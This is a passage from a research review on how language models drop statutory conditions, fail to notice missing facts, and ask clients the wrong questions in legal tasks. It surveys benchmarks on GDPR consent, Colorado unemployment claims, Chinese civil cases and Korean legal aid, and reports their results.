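The expert rules also had gaps. Under the code, a supplier has to explain how it prioritizes and escalates complaints if a consumer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The expert version covers only the unhappy consumer. Some models wrote rules for both cases and lost credit for the extra ones. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Even after agreeing on common terms, they produced rules with the same meaning only 26% to 53% of the time.

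When the researchers supplied all the snippets at once, GPT-4o matched the conclusions of 30 expert rules instead of 42, but its conditions differed in only one of those 30. It had written fewer rules, and models in this setup often merged points that needed separate rules. A grader who checked only the rules it wrote would have seen an improvement, even though more of the code was missing.

### Article 7(4) without "inter alia"

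The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets an organization process personal data on several grounds. One is consent, which the person must give freely. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to translate Article 6, which lists the grounds, into PROLEG, a programming language for legal rules and exceptions. A customized version of ChatGPT-5 wrote if-then rules and draft code from a single prompt, and legal experts reviewed the rules.

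One generated rule was based on Article 7(4), which deals with whether consent is freely given. The table shows the Article's wording beside the rule.

| Words in Article 7(4) | Their effect | The generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| "When assessing whether consent is freely given" | They introduce an assessment | Gives a verdict: "it is not freely given" |
| "utmost account shall be taken of" | They give one factor great weight | Has no equivalent, so the factor is decisive |
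| "inter alia" (among other things) | They leave room for other factors | Has no equivalent, so no other factor counts |
| "the performance of a contract […] is conditional on consent" | They describe the factor: without consent, there is no contract or service | Reverses the relationship: "consent is conditional upon services" |
| "personal data that is not necessary" | They limit the factor to processing that the contract does not need | Applies "not necessary" to the services instead |

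The generated rule omitted the words about weight, which turned a strong consideration into a sufficient reason to find consent invalid. The legal experts objected that a service can depend on consent to varying degrees, and that consent may still be free in some cases. For example, an online magazine might give free access to readers who accept its marketing emails and sell the same access for a small fee. This arrangement weighs against the magazine under Article 7(4) but still has to be assessed, whereas the generated rule makes the consent automatically invalid.

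Losing "inter alia" causes the opposite error. Suppose that an employee agrees to appear in an advertisement after a manager hints that refusing would harm her career. No contract or service depends on her consent, so the generated rule does not apply. If a program has no other rule about free consent, and treats consent as free unless a rule defeats it, it will accept hers. Written as a formula, the law requires the absence of every circumstance that would make consent unfree:

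consent ∧ ¬E₁ ∧ ¬E₂ ∧ … → valid consent

Here E₁ is a service that depends on consent, E₂ is pressure from an employer, and the dots stand for circumstances that the Article does not name. "Inter alia" covers everything after E₁. Without it, only ¬E₁ remains, and consent looks easier to obtain than it is. An answer key that lists only named conditions would not detect this omission, so it would need an item such as "other circumstances can also make consent invalid".

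The experts also found more ordinary omissions. The model included a person's right to withdraw consent but left out Article 7(2), which requires a request for consent to be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters. Article 6 allows processing that is necessary to take steps before a contract begins, if the person asked for those steps. A generated rule about unlawful processing mentioned necessity but not the person's request. The rule's stated condition is valid, but a company relying on it could start processing data without being asked.

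Other errors made the law look stricter. The model added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that is not in the source, and it limited "vital interests" to life and physical integrity. The experts considered the limit too narrow because property might qualify, but recital 46 of the regulation refers to interests essential for life. *Know Your Limits* (2026) similarly reports that models translating legal text into logic added unsupported assumptions and missed constraints that the text only implied.

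The GDPR study gives examples but no error rate, and it covers only one model setup and one article. Its prompt started from Article 6 and told the model to identify related articles itself. The model may have reconstructed Article 7(4) from memory, so ignorance of the condition is harder to rule out than in the telecoms test.

### Checking the result instead of the rule

A computer can check far more answers than expert reviewers can if it looks only at the final result. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that can be checked this way. Each comes with the relevant legal or policy text, a question, and usually the facts of a case. A model can answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which is then run. The checker compares the result with a known answer and allows a difference of up to a dollar on questions about money amounts.

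Dou and colleagues report scores on a difficult subset of the tasks. The table shows the best result from any model and method they tried.

| Subject | All tasks | Difficult tasks | Best score on difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amount owed | 100 | 35 | 46% |
| Federal tax, true or false | 276 | 30 | 70 |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 96% |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 72 |
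| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 47 |

The percentages are accuracy. The other scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 on macro-F1. The housing score can fall below 50 because the subset contains questions that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once. The subsets are small, and most scores have a margin of error of 10 to 20 points.

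Checking only a program's final answer misses many dropped conditions. In one tax case, Alice's husband died in 2016, and she maintains a home for their son. Her tax for 2017 depends on whether she counts as a surviving spouse, and the reference program checks, among other things, that she has not remarried. A program without that check would still calculate her tax correctly as $68,844, because she has not remarried, but it could give the wrong answer for someone who had.

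A reference answer can also drop a condition. One housing question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan begin in municipal court. A statute supplied with the question makes municipal court a proper place to start in districts where the district court is not operating. The rule in the reference program omits this condition, and the expected answer is "yes". A model that answered "no" because of that condition would be marked wrong.

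In their error analysis, Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, and sorted the errors into wrong rules, wrong facts, wrong numbers and programming bugs. Wrong rules accounted for more than 93% of the errors in housing law, 43% to 77% in immigration and 31% to 55% in tax. This category includes using the wrong statute and misreading eligibility criteria, so dropped conditions would probably belong there, but they did not count them separately.

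Models may also overlook a provision in a long prompt. A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the statute in a file and let models search it. With the better of the two main search setups, accuracy on the difficult tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2 and from 53% to 77%, the highest score, for Qwen3.5-397B. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%.

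The search setup also let models do calculations in Python, so the gains may not be due only to better reading. Some of the losses came from the setup's ten-minute time limit, which ended about a quarter of the open models' attempts. Scores from the two papers are not comparable. Without search, GPT-5.1 got 16% on these tax calculations in the first paper and 54% in the second. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026.

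### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether models overlook one type of condition. They gave models complete rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Their company, Aethis, develops a rule engine that it presents as a more reliable alternative to language models, so the paper's comparisons deserve some caution.

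In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In the other seven, it rejected an applicant who qualified. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. A new prompt that focused on independent checks of exemptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen to one case in 68 (1.5%), with no announced version change.

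The repeated failures show that a model can consistently misapply an exception even when the exception is in its input. Because models have improved rapidly, current ones may no longer have this weakness. Developers may try to fix omissions with a general instruction to look for exceptions, but the prompt experiment shows that the model may then apply exceptions that the facts do not support.

### What supplying the law fixes

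Most of the studies above always supplied the law, so they cannot show how much it helped. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) compared answers written with and without the law. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams three times: with no help, with sample answers to other questions, and with sample answers plus the relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher had selected by hand.

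This produced 189 answers. Seven law-faculty experts, one for each subject, graded them and could add comments. They commented on 104 answers, including 32 written with sample answers alone and 36 written with both sample answers and the statutes.

| Expert comment | Sample answers only | Sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong statutes | 11 of 32 (34%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Weak application to the facts | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

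The number of answers criticized for weak application did not change. The percentage fell only because the experts commented on four more answers in the group with statutes. Five fewer answers drew complaints about statutes, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Since comments were optional, an answer without a complaint may still have had the fault. The comments also do not separate missing statutes from wrong ones, and they include no count of the preconditions within a statute.

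Other results are consistent with this. The share of references to laws and court decisions that were false or misquoted fell from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus and from 31% to 23% for o3, but only from 12% to 10% for GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus's average grade rose from 30 to 37 out of 100, while the other two models gained about one point each, so better references improved the overall quality of their answers only slightly. All three models are now old, so the grades are weak evidence about current ones.

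Anyone supplying the law to a model also needs to know which parts matter. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) studied whether Korean companies counted as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is at the end of the amending decree, outside the main text of the law.

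Bae wrote a rule by hand and compared its results with the status companies disclosed in their annual reports. Without the transitional provision, the rule agreed with 83% to 86% of the disclosures for 2015 to 2017. Adding it raised agreement to 89% to 90%. Omitting the provision made the rule too narrow, because it excluded some companies that still had the status.

Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then wrote their own rules from different selections of the law. The main planned comparison was between a fixed list of core provisions and a fuller set that included cross-referenced and transitional provisions. Neither selection was consistently better across the models.

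The form the models had to use may have hidden some of the difference. It included a field for whether a company had qualified under the old rules, which was a clue that an earlier system existed. In an early run, a model without the transitional provision used this field to give such companies an ordinary three-year grace period. This rule had the wrong legal basis but produced correct results until 2018.

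Putting the statutes and the regulation in the model's input should therefore reduce wrong citations and omissions of conditions the model hasn't learned. It does less to prevent the model from dropping a word like "only" when restating a rule, or from mentioning the two-year limit without accounting for the fact that the pedestrian's accident was three years ago. Commercial tools that retrieve legal texts have the same problems and may also retrieve the wrong text.

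No one knows how often current models drop a condition from a statute they have been given. Researchers could find out by marking every condition in a set of statutes, asking models to restate the statutes for a lay reader, and counting the conditions that remain. They could also test each restatement on cases in which exactly one condition is unmet, to catch omissions that do not affect an ordinary case.

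## Tests that withhold a necessary fact or provision

Even when a model is given the statute, the legal result also depends on the user's facts, and people often leave some of them out. Researchers can test how a model handles this by writing a question that contains everything needed to reach a legal result, deleting one necessary fact, and checking whether the model points out the gap or reaches a result anyway.

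In the earlier example, the user claimed $15,000 from the Postal Service three months after the accident, and the denial was mailed last week. That user can sue if the suit begins within six months of the mailing date. If the question omits "last week", the user may have five months left or may have lost the right to sue a year ago. A plain "yes" or "no" would then rely on an assumption about whether the deadline has passed.

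For a rule of the form A ∧ B ∧ C → R, where no other rule leads to R, there are three possibilities:

- If the facts show that A, B and C all hold, the person has the right.
- If the facts show that any one of them fails, the person does not have the right, whatever the others turn out to be.
- If no condition is known to fail but at least one is unknown, nobody can yet say.

To make a case undecidable by deleting a fact, a test designer has to start with a case that doesn't fail for another reason. For example, if someone never named a sum, their claim fails whatever the denial date, so removing that date would not make the case undecidable.

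These tests are relevant to omission because a model must recall the six-month deadline unprompted, both to notice that the denial date is missing and to state the deadline in its answer. But the two measurements can disagree. The reply "I would need more information to answer that" passes a test that checks only whether the model held back, yet it omits the deadline. The reply "You can sue if they mailed the denial less than six months ago" states the deadline, but a strict grader might count it as a premature decision. The tests also miss steps the user has yet to take, such as suing on time, because those steps don't leave a fact missing from the question.

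### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Unemployment insurance pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Someone who resigned, or whose employer alleges misconduct, may still qualify, depending on facts that claimants and employers often fail to supply. Stanford researchers worked with Colorado's labor department on *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The department gave them its internal guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, which lists the facts they must establish for each type of case.

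One of their examples concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed its budget, and the local rate for the job was $32 to $38. To qualify, the worker must have objected to the cut, and the cut must have been unreasonable. Under the guide, adjudicators deciding whether it was unreasonable should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. The description omits whether anyone else's pay was cut, and it does not establish that the worker objected, although quitting so quickly suggests it.

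The researchers wrote 250 questions and withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of them. For those questions, the right response was that the case was inconclusive. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance by *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant passages and places them in the model's input. The table shows how often each system was right under two sets of instructions.

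| System | Complete cases, standard instructions | Undecidable cases, standard instructions | Complete cases, stronger instructions | Undecidable cases, stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

Under the standard instructions, the systems decided complete cases well but averaged 15% on undecidable ones. They did worst when a single fact was missing. Sonnet and NotebookLM recognized 7% of those cases as undecidable. GPT-5.2 recognized 70% of the cases with four missing facts, presumably because a description missing that many facts is more obviously incomplete.

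Some of this failure comes from the standard prompt, which called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that a case might be undecidable. A model that followed these instructions would tend to pick a side. The result is still relevant to ordinary users, who don't tell a chatbot that it may decline to decide either, but it measures models' default behavior rather than the most they can do.

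Sonnet denied benefits in 94 of the 139 undecidable cases (68%), although none of these cases contained a disqualifying fact. A denial could arise in two ways. The model may have applied a requirement that the facts did not address and treated it as unmet. Or it may have left out an element of misconduct that the employer's account never established, which would make the claimant look disqualified. Only the second involves an omission as this report defines it, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

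### Deciding too early and deferring too often

The stronger instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to say which facts they needed, and to check every statutory requirement. GPT-5.2's score on undecidable cases rose from 30% to 90%. However, it also began to defer in cases it could have decided, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

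Afane and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between determination and deferral, but its size depends on the model. Gemini 3 gained 50 points on undecidable cases and lost two points on complete cases. Sonnet improved on both, although it still missed more than half of the gaps.

The stronger prompt also told models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the case indicated otherwise. Adjudicators check these conditions in every claim, and the models kept listing them as missing facts. Someone therefore had to decide in advance which unstated conditions a good answer could assume. The same judgment determines whether an answer about a postal van should mention that the driver may have worked for a contractor.

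More elaborate reasoning did not remove the trade-off between deciding complete cases correctly and recognizing undecidable ones. The researchers added five established methods to GPT-5.2's stronger instructions, including working step by step and having several copies of the model debate. Working step by step raised its accuracy on complete cases from 68% to 87% but lowered its accuracy on undecidable ones from 90% to 57%. With the other four methods, its accuracy on undecidable cases was between 49% and 64%. When the researchers revised the prompts to tell the model to search explicitly for gaps, it recognized 84% to 96% of the undecidable cases across the five methods but decided only 50% to 74% of the complete ones correctly.

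An unnecessary deferral delays a claim, while a wrongful denial leaves someone without income and a wrongful approval creates a debt that the state may later try to collect. Users cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which of these errors they should prefer to risk.

### Listing the requirements before deciding

To escape the trade-off, Afane and colleagues built SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It divides the work among several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions:

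1. A retrieval step copies the relevant passages from the statutes and the guide without drawing conclusions.
2. One agent turns the passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from court decisions.
3. A second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting words, or marks it as unaddressed. For each unaddressed item, it judges whether the gap is critical.
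4. A third agent reviews these marks and can overturn them, for instance because a fact follows reasonably from what the case does state.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise, it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs.

The paper defines the gap as a set:

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

R is the set of requirements, q is the question, and F is the set of facts stated in q. Taken literally, the definition of G would include a requirement that the facts show to be unmet, in which case the correct response would be to deny the claim. The accompanying text makes clear that G is meant for requirements that the stated facts don't settle. Anything the question doesn't mention counts as unknown, so the system may not assume it did not happen.

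SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 89% on both complete and undecidable cases. The fairest comparison is with the same model in simpler setups. The researchers also merged or simplified parts of SPEC to find out which mattered.

| Arrangement (all with Sonnet 4.5) | Complete cases | Undecidable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 84% | 8% |
| Stronger instructions | 90% | 44% |
| SPEC with one agent for listing, checking and review | 83% | 75% |
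| SPEC with listing and checking merged | 85% | 73% |
| SPEC with checking and review merged | 85% | 70% |
| SPEC with fixed prompts instead of tailored ones | 86% | 83% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

Separating the jobs seems to help, adding about 14 points over a single agent. Afane and colleagues also conclude that the separate reviewer contributes most, because accuracy on undecidable cases fell furthest without it, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The three merged versions differ by at most five points, or about seven cases, and merging all three jobs lowered accuracy no more than merging two.

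All of these versions used the checklist, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. The closest evidence is the rise from 44% with the stronger instructions to 75% with the single-agent version, which had to write out the requirements and check each against the facts. That version also received whole passages from the guide and prompts tailored to each question, so the checklist may not account for the entire rise. The result is consistent with the word-list experiments by Chen, Chen and colleagues, in which models were much better at judging items one at a time than at producing a complete list.

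The checklist can contain only what the source documents contain. SPEC had the advantage of Colorado's internal guide, which the researchers cannot publish.

SPEC's behavior also depends on the underlying model. It leaned toward deciding with Gemini 3 and toward deferring with GPT-5.2. Its advantage in practice would depend on how many real claims are incomplete. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they suggest that SPEC's lead would be larger with that mix. Reweighting their results to match supports this for Sonnet with the stronger instructions, which would trail SPEC by 39 points instead of 25. But GPT-5.2 with the same instructions would score about 87%, only two points behind SPEC and about the same as a program that always answered "inconclusive".

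### Naming the gap

The Colorado scores measure whether a system deferred, not whether it identified the right missing fact. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) requires the system to name the missing fact. It contains 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with something missing, covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Practicing attorneys annotated them.

The benchmark sorts missing elements into eight categories and three kinds of gap, called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Judging by the names, a switch would be a fact that changes which rules apply, such as whether the van's driver in the postal case was a federal employee or a contractor. A gating fact would determine whether the user can proceed yet, such as whether the agency has answered the claim. A fatal prerequisite would be a requirement that ends the matter if it is not met, such as the claim reaching the agency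 within two years. The third kind is close to what this report calls a critical requirement.

Across ten frontier models, the median *recall*, the share of missing elements a model named, was 0.44, so the typical model overlooked more than half. No model scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure that combines recall with precision and gives recall more weight. Irrelevant requests lower precision, so a model could not score well by asking about everything. Some models hedged on nearly every question, and others silently invented the facts they needed. No model both handled the deficient questions properly and answered the complete ones directly, which extends the trade-off from Colorado to many more areas of law.

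A pilot study in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people themselves leave out decisive facts when describing a case. Eight law students and eight students with no legal training each read summaries of 50 Chinese civil cases. They had two minutes to read each summary, then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Legal experts had identified two details in each case that decided the outcome. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%, although their messages were of similar length. At least one decisive detail was missing from 44% of the lay students' messages and 21% of the law students'.

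Both groups had to rely on memory, so forgetting alone does not explain the difference. Legal training apparently helped people recognize which facts to keep, though eight people per group is a small sample.

The researchers gave the incomplete messages to three models, and an LLM judge sorted the replies.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
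| Gives general advice that covers the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice without discussing the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the outcome | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The paper emphasizes the first row, but the second matters as much for omission. One worker asked how to recover unpaid wages without making clear whether the employer was the boss or a foreman. A model explained what would follow in each case without saying that a fact was missing, but the worker could still learn from the answer why the employer's identity mattered. If such replies count as adequate, the models failed in about 60% to 68% of cases instead of more than 92%.

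The last row contains the clearest failures. One user had taken a neighbor's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. The neighbor then took 500 bundles of the user's cornstalks, and the user wanted 4,500 yuan for them. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely sue" and should go to court with his papers. It did not ask what the signed document said, even though the document might have given the neighbor the cornstalks.

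### Asking the user

A chatbot, unlike a written legal opinion, can ask for a missing fact. The main LexPilot benchmark tests whether newer models do this and whether asking helps. The researchers used 432 Chinese civil judgments to generate pairs of consultations that differed in whether the user disclosed the decisive details. Two legal experts checked and corrected the consultations. The researchers prompted each model to predict the court's decision if the facts were sufficient and otherwise to ask one question at a time. Another language model played the user.

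The table gives results for four of the ten models. The last three columns show agreement between the model's predictions and the court's decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistaking a dismissed claim for a successful one lowers the score more than mistaking it for a partly successful one.

| Model | Recognized that details were missing | Recognized that nothing was missing | Agreement without asking | Agreement after asking | Agreement with full facts |
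|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72% | 48% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

When allowed to ask questions, these models usually noticed missing information. They more often erred by asking for information when they already had enough, which Claude Opus 5 did in 39% of the complete consultations. Zhang, Li and colleagues accept this bias because a needless question is less likely to mislead someone than a premature conclusion. Comparison with the pilot suggests that the instructions account for much of the difference in results, although the models and consultations also changed.

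Asking questions improved the predictions of eight of the ten models, but none did as well as it had with full facts, partly because the models asked the wrong questions. When required to ask a question, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful one within two attempts in 74% of consultations, the best result. The three closed models were worst at asking about missing amounts of money and better at asking about fault and ownership. This is discouraging for the postal claim, where the amount is a critical requirement, though the Chinese cases involve calculating a sum rather than remembering to state one.

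In a further experiment, the researchers constructed conversations in which a model's questions either recovered the missing facts or avoided them. For Claude Opus 5, agreement with the court rose from 0.43 to 0.56 after useful questions and fell to 0.39 after useless ones. The other two models tested showed the same pattern, so a chatbot that asks questions may look careful but can still give a worse answer than if it had asked none.

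Longer interviews add another difficulty, because a client's account can be wrong as well as incomplete. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had models interview simulated clients for up to ten turns and then write a legal memo. The 461 cases came from Chinese and US court opinions. For each fact, annotators recorded what the client believed and what the court record supported, and on average about 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. A mistaken client resembles the user who says "I've already notified the Postal Service" without realizing that the notice was invalid.

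GPT-5.5 did best of 26 models. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for covering the relevant facts but only 0.58 for asking the follow-up questions that experts considered necessary. GLM-5.1 had a wider gap, with scores of 0.77 and 0.36. Clients volunteer a lot of information, so a model can collect many facts without asking about the doubtful ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 for addressing the legal points that the experts listed.

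The clients were cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Models did worse with dependent clients, who deferred to the lawyer, and withdrawn ones, who said little. Models also tended to adopt a client's theory of the case instead of testing it. Someone who doesn't know which facts matter is likely to behave like the dependent client, and is also least able to notice an omission.

Detecting missing information and conducting an interview appear to be separate skills. In LexPilot, LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in Chinese law, recognized incomplete consultations better than all five larger open general models but was worse than most of them at asking useful questions. It came last in DLawBench.

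### Withholding the law instead of the facts

Researchers can also leave the user's question intact and remove part of the law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 279 multiple-choice questions of this kind, built from 22 consultations at a Korean legal aid organization. Each question came with all the statutory provisions needed to answer it, only some of them, or only related provisions that did not answer it. The model had to pick the missing provision from four options, one of which was always that no further law was needed. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

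| Model and setting | All provisions supplied | Some missing | Only unhelpful provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 89% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97% | 65% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 33% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 88% | 65% | 72% |

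Most models did worse with some of the relevant provisions than with none. A partial set looks complete, much as a case missing a single fact looks decidable. A tool that retrieves the two statutory sections on postal claims but not the regulation creates the same problem.

More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen better at recognizing a sufficient set of provisions and worse at recognizing a partial one. Gemini barely changed. The standard version of Qwen scored highest on partial sets, but it also asked for more law in two-thirds of the cases where it already had everything it needed. Reasoning therefore made two of the models more inclined to decide, as step-by-step work did for GPT-5.2 in Colorado. Lou and Shin cite a study of other fields, which found that training models to reason reduced their willingness to abstain by an average of 24%. A model that reasons may find a plausible route to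 an answer and stop looking for what is missing. Results for the newer models in LexPilot show that a direct instruction to ask can have the opposite effect.

Jung and colleagues suspect that the supplied provisions can cue models to recall the missing one and use it in their answers. To test this, they tried to reduce recall of Korean law by placing unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers before the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on partial sets of provisions rose by up to 4.4% at low reasoning effort but did not change meaningfully at minimal effort. Adding random characters instead had almost no effect.

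If this explanation is right, some of the recorded errors would not harm a user. A model that learned the missing provision correctly in training can still include its conditions in an answer, but training cannot supply the date the Postal Service mailed a particular person's denial. Withholding law therefore tests whether a model distinguishes the supplied text from what it learned in training, and only withholding facts guarantees that the model lacks something it needs. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than answering a real question, because the test shows the missing provision.

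### Deleted facts and real gaps

When a test deletes a fact from a case, the designer knows what is missing and that it mattered, and the rest of the case stays intact. Real gaps are messier, as Afane and colleagues acknowledge. A claimant may describe an event ambiguously, the employer may contradict that account, and lawyers may disagree about whether a fact is relevant.

Real questions also lack many facts at once, most of them unimportant. The pedestrian's first message might omit the date, the town, the injuries, the weather and the driver's name. Asking for all of them would be tiresome for the user, but a chatbot that asked only for the driver's name would overlook the deadline. LexPilot removes only the details that decided the dispute, so it provides little evidence of how well models separate important gaps from trivial ones in a vague message.

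It is unclear whether orderly test cases make models look better or worse than natural questions would. A missing fact may be harder to notice in an otherwise complete case, and the Colorado systems did worst when only one fact was missing. A vague message might make a model more cautious, but the model could respond with a general request for more details that never mentions the deadline. Of these materials, the students' messages in the LexPilot pilot are the closest to natural questions, but even they were based on a court's orderly account of the facts.

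## Answers graded against lawyers' lists of required points

A test that withholds a fact shows how a model handles one gap, which the test's designer created. To find everything an answer leaves out, a grader needs an answer key, and lawyers usually write the keys for legal questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. A lawyer writes a question, or adapts one from practice, and lists the points that a complete answer must contain.
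2. Another lawyer reviews the list, ideally before anyone has seen a model's answer.
3. The model answers in its own words, without seeing the list.
4. A person or an LLM judge compares the answer with the list and marks each point as present, partial or absent.

Take the short answer to the pedestrian quoted earlier. It said to send the Postal Service a written claim within two years of the accident and, if the Postal Service denied the claim, to sue in federal court. A strict grader might mark it like this:

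| Required point | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim to the agency | Present | The answer says to send one |
| Definite sum of money | Absent | The answer does not mention an amount |
| Claim reaches the agency within two years | Partial | A claim mailed on the last day would arrive too late |
| Written denial, or six months without a decision | Partial | The answer mentions only a denial |
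| Lawsuit within six months of the mailing of the denial | Absent | The answer gives no time limit for suing |

A more lenient grader would accept "send within two years", but two of the five points are missing on any reading.

These marks cannot record a point that is present but wrong, such as a deadline wrongly given as three years. Many benchmarks give no credit for either a missing point or a wrong one, so a low score may reflect omissions, errors or both. How well a benchmark measures omission depends largely on whether it records omissions and errors separately.

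### Case-specific lists in Chinese law

One of the largest collections of lawyers' lists is in Chinese. For Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, 39 legal experts wrote 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items, spending an average of three hours on each question. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Public legal consultation (60 questions).** A client tells a vague, emotional or misleading story, and the model asks follow-up questions. The rubric lists important facts that the client left out, such as whether a particular person signed a loan document.
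- **Practical case analysis (750 questions).** The model gives a conclusion, the relevant facts, its reasoning and the statutes that apply.
- **Legal document generation (40 questions).** The model turns a client's disorganized account into a complaint or a defense.

Each rubric is specific to its case, and at least one is a list of legal preconditions. Its case involves a phone owner who sues a repair business that refuses to return the phone, and the model must decide whether the suit meets the filing conditions in Article 122 of China's Civil Procedure Law. An answer earns ten points for each of four conditions it analyzes: the plaintiff has standing, the defendant is identifiable, the claim is specific and has stated grounds, and the dispute is a civil one the court can hear. The question says that the owner sued in a court with jurisdiction, so the rubric does not require the answer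 to discuss jurisdiction further.

Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded the answers of 24 models, including its own. Its instructions for case analysis were "Award points if mentioned; deduct points if omitted". The table shows the percentage of available points that five of the models earned.

| Model | Overall | Consultation | Case analysis | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
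| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 66.4 | 70.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.8 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 |

GPT-5.2's first place is doubtful because its separate scores for complaints and defenses, 58.3 and 63.4, average 60.8, not the reported 68.6. With 60.8 instead, its overall score would be 67.3, just behind GPT-5.

In case analysis, GPT-5.2 earned 88% of the points for facts, 70% for conclusions, 60% for reasoning and 49% for statutes. An answer normally gets five points for each correct citation, so the model omitted or got wrong about half of the expected citations. The share it omitted must be smaller, because citing a repealed provision or misquoting one also loses points. An answer can also omit a citation without omitting the precondition, for example by stating a deadline correctly without naming the article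 that imposes it.

Points lost for reasoning are harder to interpret. On some questions, steps earn credit only if the model takes them in a fixed order, so an answer could contain every required step and still receive no credit for reasoning.

Shi and colleagues describe a dispute in which it is hard to tell an omission from an error. A buyer paid 50,000 yuan for cryptocurrency mining machines, rejected them because they were not the agreed model, and wanted the money back with interest. According to the answer key, the first step was to decide whether the contract was valid, because regulations restrict the trade in such machines. The language model wrote that no law explicitly prohibited the sale, treated the contract as valid and went straight to breach of contract. Shi and colleagues say that it skipped the first step, but another grader could say that it took the step and got it wrong.

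They also sorted the errors in low-scoring answers, which comprised 183 consultations, 200 case analyses and 183 documents. In case analysis, all six models they compared, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, left out key facts and core statutes, and all except Claude 4.5 left out reasoning steps. In documents, all six were weak at checking whether the court had jurisdiction. Models also drafted lawsuits for clients who had no standing to sue, a mistake more common with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3-Max.

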